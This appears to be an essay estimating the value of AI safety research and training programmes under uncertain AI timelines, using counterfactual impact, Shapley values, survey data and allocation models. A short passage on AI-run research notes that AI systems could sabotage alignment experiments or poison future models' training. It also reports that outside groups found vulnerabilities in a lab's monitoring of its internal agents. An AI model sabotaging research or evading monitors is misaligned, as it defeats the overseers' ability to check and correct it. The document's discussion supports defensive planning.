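- If the deadline falls between A and B, people have the result in time only because of the programme.
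- If the deadline comes after B, people would have had the result in time anyway.

The value of the programme is therefore:

value = effect of having the result in time × probability that the deadline falls between A and B

Suppose a programme will deliver a method for detecting sabotage by AI systems in January 2029, and other researchers would deliver it in January 2031 anyway. If companies have the method by the deadline, it cuts the risk of disaster by two percentage points. A planner gives a 15% chance that the deadline comes before 2029, 25% that it falls in 2029 or 2030, and 60% that it comes later. The programme makes a difference only if the deadline falls in 2029 or 2030, so it is worth 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 points. Ignoring the other researchers would mean multiplying the two points by the 85% chance that the programme's method is ready in time, which gives 1.7 points, more than three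 times too much.

The next table keeps the programme the same and changes only the forecast.

| Forecast | Deadline before 2029 | 2029–2030 | 2031 or later | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 25% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Mostly early | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.3 |
| Mostly late | 5% | 10% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Concentrated in the gap | 15% | 70% | 15% | 1.4 |

In the original forecast, all of the programme's value comes from the quarter of the probability that falls in the two-year gap, where its leverage is the full two points. The median deadline comes after 2030, and others would have finished by then, so a planner who considered only that date would conclude that the programme is worthless. Moving the forecast earlier or later can reduce the value, so hearing that AI is coming sooner isn't enough to tell whether the programme has become more useful.

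The planner may not be sure that anyone else would produce the method. If there is a 20% chance that nobody would, the programme's value rises from 0.5 to 0.74 points, because when nobody else produces the method, the programme matters whenever the deadline comes after January 2029.

Other research may also depend on the result. Suppose a second method builds on the first, takes two more years and is worth another two points. The programme then brings the second method forward from 2033 to 2031. If 20 of the 60 percentage points of probability on late deadlines fall in 2031 and 2032, having the second method earlier adds 0.4 points, nearly as much as the first method adds. There is no such gain if the people who would develop the second method are waiting for something else, such as more capable models.

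### Training on human feedback

The best-documented case is RLHF (training on human ratings). Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a safety project, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, he explained in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) why he still stood behind the work. He was judging in hindsight and had a stake in the answer, and nobody can test what would have happened without his work.

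Christiano's main argument for the safety benefits is that people can't work productively on harder alignment problems until they have basic solutions. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with such training. Once this training worked, researchers could study how it actually failed. More ambitious methods, such as debate, also use many of the same components.

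He thought RLHF was not yet very important to commercial AI profits, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten, and that it had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He was sure that someone would have developed RLHF eventually, and he thought the team behind ChatGPT would have found it, or something equally good, without him.

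A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about how large the commercial effect was and how replaceable the work was. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, mostly because of RLHF. The commenter also said that Anthropic was the only other lab to have set up its own RLHF system since OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, and that many of the same people worked there. If RLHF was bound to happen, the commenter argued, one might have expected other labs to be further along.

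Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. The public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, offers some evidence of how well other methods could have replaced RLHF, but it can't settle the question because it is one product with an unknown training history. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that the commenter called it "economically unviable". This suggests that the next best method was a poor substitute for RLHF. Another participant answered that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

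The two sides disagreed less once they estimated the delay. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano could accept. He thought that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have come one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the extra money would go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI.

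Whether a few weeks matter depends on what else people need the time for. Suppose RLHF research brought one useful safety result forward by two years, or 104 weeks, but also brought every deadline forward by some number of weeks. If all safety results are equally valuable and the deadline is equally likely to fall in any week, the exchange is worthwhile as long as the number of other results that lose those weeks is less than:

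- 104, if deadlines come one week sooner;
- 26, if they come four weeks sooner;
- 6.5, if they come sixteen weeks sooner.

These figures exaggerate the harm because they attribute the whole effect of ChatGPT to RLHF. Christiano also thought that most of the effective safety work would happen later, on systems much closer to being dangerous. He expected that avoiding RLHF would only have postponed some progress and made it more sudden when it came, so delay in those years would have helped little.

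Another critic argued that safety researchers' work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing AI. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. If the work did speed up AI, one still has to weigh that harm against the benefits.

His answer is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. Someone who says that RLHF did little commercial damage because others would soon have developed it can't also take credit for its safety benefits as if nobody else would ever have developed it.

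The two effects can still differ in size because they began at different times. Suppose OpenAI had RLHF working in 2019 and it first mattered commercially at the end of 2022. If others would have developed it in 2021, safety researchers got a two-year head start and no product arrived sooner. If others would have developed it only at the end of 2024, the head start was more than five years, but commercial use also came two years early. Christiano's defence is close to the first case, since he wrote that his team worked on RLHF before it was a big deal commercially and that others would have developed it once it was.

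But a head start helps only if researchers can use it. Christiano said the most compelling argument against his impact was that most follow-up research had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results on much smaller models, but was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. If the follow-up work had to wait for the same models that made RLHF profitable, much of the head start was wasted. The evidence therefore fits a modest effect on both safety and commercial progress better than a large effect on either.

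### Why credits can add up to more than the total

Christiano also argued that the $10 billion estimate was too generous, because OpenAI's existence, the invention of the transformer, Google's decisions and the release of GPT-3 all affected AI investment as well. If each got credit on the same scale, the credits would add up to many times the actual change in investment.

This can happen even when every estimate is correct. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives examples in which counterfactual impact seems to fail as a measure because several people contribute. If ChatGPT needed a capable language model, a way to train it and a convenient interface, removing any one would have prevented its success, so the people behind each part can correctly say that the whole success depended on them.

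Suppose a safety project needs $1 million from each of two funders and would produce 15 units of benefit. The project fails if either funder withholds its money, so each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units. Adding those impacts together gives 30 units, twice the benefit the project produces.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this double counting. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds on joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could join. Here, the first funder to join adds nothing and the second adds 15. Each funder is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 7.5. The encyclopedia entry *Shapley values* explains that the shares always add up to the total and that people who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

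Now suppose each funder could instead spend the $1 million on a separate project worth 10 units. The table shows the total benefit.

| | Second funder pays for the joint project | Second funder pays for a separate project |
|---|---|---|
| **First funder pays for the joint project** | 15 | 10 |
| **First funder pays for a separate project** | 10 | 20 |

If each funder expects the other to pay for the joint project, each compares the 15 units gained by joining with the 10 it could achieve separately, and pays too. Together they achieve 15 units when they could have had 20. They could have avoided this by using the Shapley value, which credits each funder with 7.5 units for the joint project, less than the 10 each could achieve separately.

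But if the second funder has already paid and can't get the money back, relying on the Shapley value would lead the first funder to the wrong choice. The separate project still looks better, at 10 against 7.5, but choosing it would leave the world with 10 units instead of 15. The first funder should compare these two totals, which is the counterfactual comparison. If neither has paid, they should talk and choose the best cell in the table together.

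Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards, for example when a foundation judges the record of the people it has supported. Consider a result worth 60 units that needs one theorist and either of two labs. The theorist's counterfactual impact is 60, because there would be no result without them. Each lab's is zero, because the other lab would have done the work. The Shapley values are 40 for the theorist and 10 for each lab, which seems a fairer record of who did what. But a researcher choosing a job should not join the second lab for its 10 units if the first lab is certain to finish in time.

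### When AI does much of the research

AI systems are now among those who might do the work instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of a company's research AI performs. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, adds that the share had been 1% in March, and that Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research but was not fully autonomous in any part of it.

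The 26% measures who directs the work, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of Anthropic's results would have come without its staff. It also doesn't measure how much sooner the results come. METR estimated that directly, concluding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts in response. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company and about fifteen interviews with staff.

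According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a summary of the assessment, METR measured the doubling against the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

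The speed-up of individual researchers may be much larger, according to a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better algorithms. Growth in computing power had not sped up, so algorithms must have been improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
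2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery through labour alone takes four times the labour. A speed-up of two to three times therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra considers the result very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

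Even if other researchers work ten times as fast, they may not catch up with a safety project before the deadline, because the deadline also comes sooner if AI itself is improving faster. Suppose that in the earlier example AI progress doubles in speed from January 2029, just as the programme delivers its method for detecting sabotage. The other researchers still have work left that would have taken them two years at the old pace. The programme's value now depends on how much faster they can do it.

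| Speed-up of the others' safety work | AI progress before they finish, in years at the old pace | Chance that the deadline comes first | Value in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 2 times | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 10 times | 0.4 | 5% | 0.1 |

If safety research and AI progress speed up equally, the programme is worth exactly what it was before. It becomes more valuable if AI can't help with this kind of safety work, and loses most of its value if AI helps with safety much more than with making models more capable.

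Nobody has good figures for that comparison. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a 2026 paper, lists it among the things that existing data may not capture, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July, about 6% of its computing power for AI research went to safety. The share was higher, 12%, for research that AI carried out. These figures may be somewhat low because Anthropic counted work that served both aims equally as capability research, but most of the AI-run research still went into making models more capable.

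The effect will vary by project. AI could probably soon do projects with a clear procedure and score, such as running an existing test for deception on fifty more models or rewriting a research tool to run faster. If AI makes such work ten times as fast by 2028, a task that takes a year today will take about five weeks. A researcher who doesn't need the results before then should do something else first.

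It makes less sense to wait for AI to do the work that people need before they can trust it. A blog post also called *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that AI systems could sabotage alignment experiments or poison the training of future models. A company needs ways to detect sabotage before it relies on AI for research that people can't check. The detection methods have to be ready by then, so AI researchers that become trustworthy only later can't develop them in time. An untrusted system could help by writing code or inventing attacks for people to examine, but it can't certify that the detection works.

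Other people can, though, and companies have their own reasons to try. Anthropic says it screens every action its research agents take, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents during a three-week exercise. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. Its own staff might have found them eventually, in which case the outsiders' contribution was to get them fixed sooner.

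Some research is harder to replace because human attention is scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. If AI produces ten times as many safety results and people can check only as many as before, most will go unchecked or unused. A method that lets one person reliably check ten times as much would then be more useful than another batch of results, and people would need it before that batch arrives.

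## How do people put numbers on a research programme?

Most published estimates in AI safety put a value on a career or training programme, and few assess a particular line of research. These estimates still depend on how much one more person reduces the risk, and how much of that person's work others would have done anyway.

### The average researcher and the next one

In 2022, someone deciding whether to work on AI safety posted an estimate on the Effective Altruism Forum. It covered cases where AI would be misaligned by default but safety work might plausibly help. The author gave the whole field a 10% chance of averting disaster in those cases, then divided this by the expected number of researchers. With 1,000 researchers, each accounts for 0.01 percentage points.

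A commenter objected that 500 people would have a lot more than half the chance that 1,000 people would have, so the next person to join adds less than the average. Logarithmic returns show when this is right. If work starts to help once the field has N₀ researchers, and a is a constant:

P = a ln(N/N₀)

average effect per researcher = a ln(N/N₀) / N

effect of one more researcher = a / N

The average effect per researcher is ln(N/N₀) times the marginal effect. Throughout the table, the chance is 10% with 1,000 researchers, so the average is always 0.01 percentage points.

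| Researchers needed before work starts to help | Chance of success with 500 | Effect of one more at 1,000, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5% | 0.0022 |
| 100 | 7.0% | 0.0043 |
| 500 | 0% | 0.0144 |

The commenter is right if the field is more than about 2.7 times the size at which its work starts to help, because ln(2.7) is about 1. The last row is closer to the view of another reader, who imagined that even a researcher a hundred times better than anyone else couldn't make AI safe alone, but a whole organisation might.

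The author then added a correction in which each new researcher contributes less than the one before, at a rate based on what halving the field would do. If halving it would cut the chance from 10% to 7%, the next researcher's effect is 38% of the average under this method and 43% under the logarithmic curve. These results are close, so someone who can estimate the effect of halving the field doesn't need to know the exact shape of the curve.

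The same author expected most of the value to come from outside the median scenario, so the work would probably look less useful in hindsight. But the spreadsheet compared people with different opinions about AI, and didn't estimate what one person with a spread of forecasts could achieve in each scenario.

### A career in dollars

In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026), a first-year university student, wanted to know how much someone would have to give to global health charities to do as much good as one new safety researcher. Hazem used returns per doubling from the start and meant the main inputs to be sceptical.

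| Input | Default |
|---|---|
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Relative cut in that risk per doubling of research | 5% |
| Research by the whole field | 15,000 researcher-years |
| The new graduate's research, adjusted for inexperience | 1.7 researcher-years |
| Share that nobody equally good would have done | 30% |
| Lives at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 |

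Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00016 of a doubling. Multiplying everything together gives roughly 1,650 lives, which would cost $6.6 million to save through donations. Hazem's total is $13.6 million, about twice as much, so the calculator must include steps that the post leaves out. Hazem then spread the total over the career, allowed for donations being worth less if AI is close, and got $5.1 million a year.

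The two inputs that matter most for a researcher's own contribution have almost no evidence behind them. Hazem calls the 30% a judgement call. The 5% comes from the comment on the 2022 estimate, where it was part of an illustration.

Hazem wrongly attributed a risk figure of 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member pointed out in May that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. That is 33 times as high and would raise the result to about $170 million a year. Hazem left the article unchanged and now endorses it only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

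Even with sceptical inputs, an estimate isn't a lower limit on the value of safety work, because the work can do harm. In the comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the whole difficulty is making the effect positive, since useless work takes up attention and exaggerated results create false hope. Another commenter thought that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell. Hazem suggested including a 10% chance that research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise reduce it. That lowers the expected value of a career by only a fifth. With the same 10% chance, the expected value falls to zero if the possible harm is nine times the possible benefit.

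Hazem separates three scenarios: AI arrives and goes well, AI causes a catastrophe, or AI hasn't arrived yet. These change only the estimated value of the donations, since a child saved from malaria might soon have been saved by AI anyway. For the research career, Hazem instead uses a single end date of about 2033, 3.6 years after graduation.

Estimating the student's work from a single arrival date for AI gives the wrong amount, even if that date is the correct average. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in January 2029, before the student graduates, or in January 2037. With Hazem's adjustments for inexperience, the student does no useful research in the first case and 4.9 years' worth in the second. The average is 2.4 years, compared with 1.7 if we use only the average date, though each of those years would count for less in 2037 because the field would be larger.

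### Research years as a currency

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, without estimating the risk of catastrophe. It uses models built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. One quality-adjusted research year is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with altered inputs).

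Other work counts for more or less. An hour of a professor's time is worth ten of a scientist's, and an hour of a PhD student's or engineer's is worth a tenth. The expected total for one participant is:

research years = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

The modellers calculate this integral over 60 years, with and without the programme, and the difference is the benefit. In their simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist for 58 years. Without the programme, the students would work on topics irrelevant to safety, so each adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years. The programme therefore adds 11.6 research years, or 58 per million dollars.

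The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
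| One excellent PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

In the model, a scientist can add 84 research years in one year because the model assumes the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It also assumes that the scientist would have done nothing relevant without the money. If half of the scientist's work would have been on the same topic anyway, the figure falls to 42.

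The estimate for undergraduate stipends changed greatly as more factors were included. It began at 560 research years per million dollars and rose to 2,600 after accounting for the students' chances of becoming researchers. Accounting for ability and relevance raised it to 18,000. Adjusting for productivity, the chance of leaving AI and the time discount then cut it to 340.

Most inputs were first guesses, often made after "a short moment of thought", and the modellers hadn't been able to discuss the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers. They found that two plausible views about which topics are relevant could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000. The formula also values every research year equally, regardless of how many other people are in the field, and includes only effects on the participants. If a student gets a job that an equally good applicant would have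 taken, the model still counts the gain.

The model accounts for timelines through its discount rate, which makes research 20% less valuable for each year of delay. The modellers' main reason was that young research fields grow quickly and people who join early influence everyone who joins later, much as in Cotton-Barratt's second model. They added that short timelines would justify a higher rate. At 20%, a year of research done eight years from now is worth 0.17 times as much as one done today. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because better AI models will be available to study, would value that later year at 4.3 times as much as one today, about 26 times the discounted value.

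Changing the discount rate affects all the student programmes by similar amounts, except the student group. Because the group includes PhD students who will produce research sooner, it ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones. Whether to favour it therefore depends heavily on which dates one is planning for.

But a constant discount is a poor substitute for separate scenarios. If the whole 20% reflected the chance that the deadline comes in any given year, the median wait would be about three years and the chance of waiting more than 25 years would be 0.4%. In March, Kokotajlo forecast a similar median wait but put the chance of waiting more than 25 years at 10%.

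### Asking people what they would have done

In such a model, the estimate of what would have happened without the programme usually comes from the participants. In 2024, MATS, a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship.

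Combining those two answers leaves out most of what a funder needs to know. If "possibly" means a 20% chance and "probably" an 80% chance, the fellowship could be responsible for anywhere from 16% to 62% of the publications, depending on how the 78% divides between the two answers. Only 10% of alumni said the fellowship had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

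The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend. People that determined may well have found another way into the field. For its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked scholars what they might have done otherwise and allowed several answers. Of those scholars, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% chose a technology job unrelated to alignment. The programme may have changed the second group's topic, while it gave the first group better conditions for the same kind of work.

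In the third quarter of 2025, 123 MATS alumni answered another survey. An unsigned analysis describes their replies as evidence about the upper bound of the programme's impact, because successful and engaged alumni are more likely to answer. Thirty-two people credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with a stronger résumé and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the field's research, while a stronger résumé or a reference may mainly affect which of two good applicants gets a job.

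*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Asya, 2026) describes two surveys by the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya works on the team that ran them, which funds training, events and similar projects and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. In 2020 and 2023, the team asked people who worked on catastrophic risks, or were likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation the team was funding. Among the 329 respondents, 25% named a university group and 20% named the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

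Open-ended survey questions avoid prompting people with a programme's name. But an important influence may not have changed the outcome, and four influences can each get credit for the same career, as the funders did in the Shapley example. The surveys also leave out people who attended a programme and then did something else, so they can't show what share of participants it brings into the field. Asya accepts that there is no rigorous comparison here with the value of direct research.

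BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, could use alumni's original applications to estimate its impact, rather than rely on memory alone. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of 342 alumni were working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 before the course. Of the 105 newcomers, 20 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied. After comparing these applications with the alumni's later careers and survey answers, BlueDot concluded that most of the 20 would not have entered the field without the course. The other 85 already had tentative plans, and BlueDot claimed only that it had sped these people up and made them more effective.

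Suppose a career change adds ten years of safety work and a speed-up adds six months. If all 20 changed careers because of the course, and the other 85 were speed-ups, the total is (20 × 10) + (85 × 0.5) = 242.5 years. Counting all 105 as career changes would give 1,050 years. Even the smaller figure could be too high, because ChatGPT came out later in 2022 and probably drew in some people who had shown no interest in January.

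Different ways of counting can also give different results for the same programme. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, assessed AI Safety Camp at its organisers' request. Arb's directors had attended the camp. The assessment combined a survey answered by about 10% of participants with their own research on 101 people's careers. The last column assumes a camp with 100 participants and a budget of $300,000, the top of the organisers' range.

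| How they counted new researchers | Share of participants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Published on AI only after the camp | 21 of 101, or 20.8% | $14,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal in the survey | 4 of 24, or 16.7% | $72,000 divided by 4, or $18,000 |
| Plausibly changed career, after a closer look | 8 of 101, or 7.9% | $38,000 |
| Called it pivotal, counting everyone who didn't reply as a no | 4 of 249, or 1.6% | $187,000 |

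Holton and Yagudin preferred the third figure and settled on a range of 5–10%. They used the grants database of the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, to estimate that an existing safety researcher costs about $80,000 a year. A new researcher seems good value at $14,000, but $187,000 would pay for more than two years of an existing researcher's work.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

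*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) audited 17 training programmes, including MATS and BlueDot. None had published a comparison between participants and similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, says Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme in detail, but Coefficient Giving hasn't published the findings.

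The audit recommends a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly equal in ability, so a difference in their later careers is probably due to the programme. Outside AI, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) used government records on applicants from 1996 to 2008 to study American biomedical fellowships, and found an effect on later careers.

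MATS would have plenty of applicants to compare, since about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places in summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection data (MATS, 2026). In earlier rounds, application information explained only 8–34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. That range covers only admitted applicants, so it probably understates how well applications separate strong candidates from weak ones. Still, the ranking of applicants close to the cutoff is probably largely luck.

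Suppose that 48 of 60 fellows (80%) and 36 of 60 near misses (60%) work on safety eighteen months later. The programme's estimated effect is 20 percentage points, or 12 extra people, with a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With 15 people in each group, the margin is about 32 points, which is too wide to distinguish a 20-point effect from no effect. Many programmes are that small, so the audit suggests pooling their data.

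Even among the 12 people, some took jobs that employers could have filled equally well with someone else. If that is true of half of them, the programme has added only six researchers, an eighth of the 48 it might advertise. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on this second question. The audit also cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026, which suggests that employers have many junior candidates to choose from.

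Rejected applicants may also join another programme. The comparison then measures how much better MATS is than the next option, which is what a funder of MATS alone needs to know, but it would understate what the field would lose if every programme closed.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety work as fast as possible. He opposed choosing fellows by lottery to measure the effect, because AI may be only a few years away and even slightly weaker cohorts could be a significant loss. The basic version of the audit needs no lottery because programmes already have past applicants' scores, though they would need a legal basis for using them.

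If speed is the main benefit, its value depends on how likely the deadline is to fall in the time gained. Gaining six months is worth ten times as much if the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each year as it is if the chance is 2%. None of the surveys makes this adjustment. In comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a reader asked whether short timelines favour direct work. The reply was that new people often do useful work within a year, so most training still looks good even if AI comes very soon, though high-school programmes are the main exception.

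### One programme in three scenarios

The Multiplier post's calculation for a policy degree is one of the few that vary leverage by period. A calculation for a research programme can do the same, and state the chance of finishing and the risk of replacement explicitly. Suppose a team wants two years of funding to develop a test for hidden goals in AI models. The probabilities for early, middle and late AI are the ones used earlier, and all the other numbers are invented.

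| | Early AI | Middle | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of finishing in time | 35% | 80% | 95% |
| Share not replaced | 80% | 50% | 15% |
| Cut in risk if finished and not replaced, in points | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Leverage of the programme, in points | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.057 |
| Probability × leverage | 0.084 | 0.120 | 0.011 |

"Share not replaced" is the chance that nobody else would have an equally good test by the deadline. Leverage is the product of the three rows above it. The programme cuts the overall risk by about 0.215 percentage points.

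The programme has the most leverage if AI comes early, but the middle scenario contributes more because it is more probable. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for early AI to contribute as much as the middle scenario.

| Input | Starting value | Value at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early AI, taken from the middle scenario | 30% | 37% |
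| Chance of finishing before early AI | 35% | 50% |
| Share not replaced if AI is early | 80% | None, even at 100% |
| Cut in risk if AI is early | 1.0 | 1.43 |
| Chance of finishing before the middle date | 80% | 56% |
| Share not replaced in the middle scenario | 50% | 35% |
| Cut in risk in the middle scenario | 0.6 | 0.42 |

In this example, late AI comes first only if the test is far more valuable there. Even if nobody else would develop the test, late AI would contribute only 0.076 points.

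A shift of seven percentage points in the probability of early AI is small compared with how much forecasts moved in 2026. The share not replaced is at least as uncertain. Nobody has measured it for research results, and BlueDot's count of new researchers could be 20 or 105 depending on who gets the credit. A planner could reasonably set this share at 30% in the middle scenario instead of 50%, which would rank early AI first.

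But changing which scenario comes first doesn't necessarily change what the team should do. Suppose the team could leave out the hardest part of the test and finish a year sooner. The simpler test has 60% of the full version's effect, and its chances of being ready in time are 65% for early AI, 95% for the middle scenario and 100% for late AI. If the shares not replaced stay the same, its leverage is 0.31, 0.17 and 0.036 points respectively. With the original scenario probabilities, it cuts the risk by 0.186 points, less than the full version's 0.215.

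If probability again moves from the middle scenario to the early one, early AI becomes the largest contributor to expected benefit when its probability reaches 37%, but the simpler test becomes the better choice only at about 59%. A team that gives early AI a 45% chance should therefore still build the full version, even though most of its expected benefit comes from the early scenario.

Changing one input at a time can also mislead when the inputs move together. If AI comes early because it is speeding up research, the team is more likely to finish, but so are its rivals. Raising the chance of finishing before early AI from 35% to 50% was enough to make the early scenario contribute as much as the middle one. If the same speed-up also lowers the share not replaced from 80% to 55%, the early scenario contributes 0.083 points, almost the same as before either input changed.

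## How should one person, and a whole field, divide their effort?

A team can work out what its programme would add in each scenario, but the answer depends on what everyone else is doing. If every team aimed at the scenario with the largest weight, nobody would work on the others. A field has to decide how many people each scenario should get, while a newcomer only has to find where one more person would help most.

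### The field's shares

Suppose again that returns are logarithmic and that work aimed at one scenario does nothing in the others. If w is a scenario's planning weight and x is the effort on it, the field wants to make this as large as it can with the people it has:

sum of (w × ln x)

One more person on a scenario is worth w/x, where w is the scenario's weight and x is the effort already going into it. If w/x is higher in one scenario than in another, moving someone to the higher one is an improvement, so the best division makes w/x equal everywhere, with effort proportional to weight. More generally, when returns diminish, *Concave and convex altruism* recommends spending on the option with the best marginal returns until another option beats it.

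With the earlier weights of 37% for early AI, 54% for the middle scenario and 9% for late AI, a field of 1,000 people should put 370 people on early AI, 540 on the middle scenario and 90 on late AI. These weights have to compare the scenarios as if each received the same amount of work. Someone who gives early AI extra weight because few people work on it, and then divides that weight by the number of people working on it, counts its neglect twice.

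Small errors in dividing the effort do little harm. If a field of 1,000 people puts 600 on early AI, 350 on the middle scenario and 50 on late AI, it does as well as a correctly divided field of about 900. If it instead puts 900 on the middle scenario and 50 on each of the others, it does only as well as a correctly divided field of about 600. Planning almost entirely for the middle scenario therefore wastes about 40% of the effort in this example, even though that scenario has the largest weight.

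The proportional rule depends on logarithmic returns. If one more person is worth w divided by x^η, the best shares are proportional to w^(1/η):

| η | Fall in the value of one more person when effort doubles | Early AI | Middle | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 23% | 27% | 73% | Under 1% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| 2 | 75% | 37% | 45% | 18% |

Open Philanthropy has used the first value for donations to GiveWell's charities, and logarithmic returns as its default for its own grants. The more slowly returns diminish, the more a field should concentrate on the scenario with the largest weight.

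In 2026 Ord applied the proportional rule to research questions that AI systems might answer before anyone needs the answers. If there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than a hundred times as much work on a question as people could do now, human work on it loses about half its expected value. The question should then get half as much effort as an equally important one that AI won't get to. If the chance is 90%, it should get a tenth as much. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% sure that AI will do the work in time, because outside researchers may not have access to the best systems, people may need the answer early, and AI may become good at engineering before it is good at philosophy.

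The discount may not change what one person should work on. Ord points out that someone's best project of one type is fairly often more than twice as good as their best project of another, which is enough to outweigh a 50% chance that AI will do the work.

### Where the next person should go

A newcomer can't rearrange the field, so they should look for the highest ratio of weight to existing effort.

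| | Early AI | Middle | Late AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 37% | 54% | 9% |
| Existing effort | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Weight divided by effort | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.80 |

The next person should work on late AI, even though that scenario has the smallest weight. In a field of 1,000, it needs only eight or nine recruits before another person would do as much good in the middle scenario. From then on, six recruits should work on the middle scenario for every one who works on late AI. Nobody new should work on early AI until the field has grown to about 1,600 people.

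This causes trouble when many people choose at once. If a hundred graduates of training programmes all read the same table and go into late AI, they triple the work on it and lower its ratio to 0.6. The best division would send 79 of them to the middle scenario and 21 to late AI. Graduates who can't coordinate could get close to that split by each choosing at random with those probabilities.

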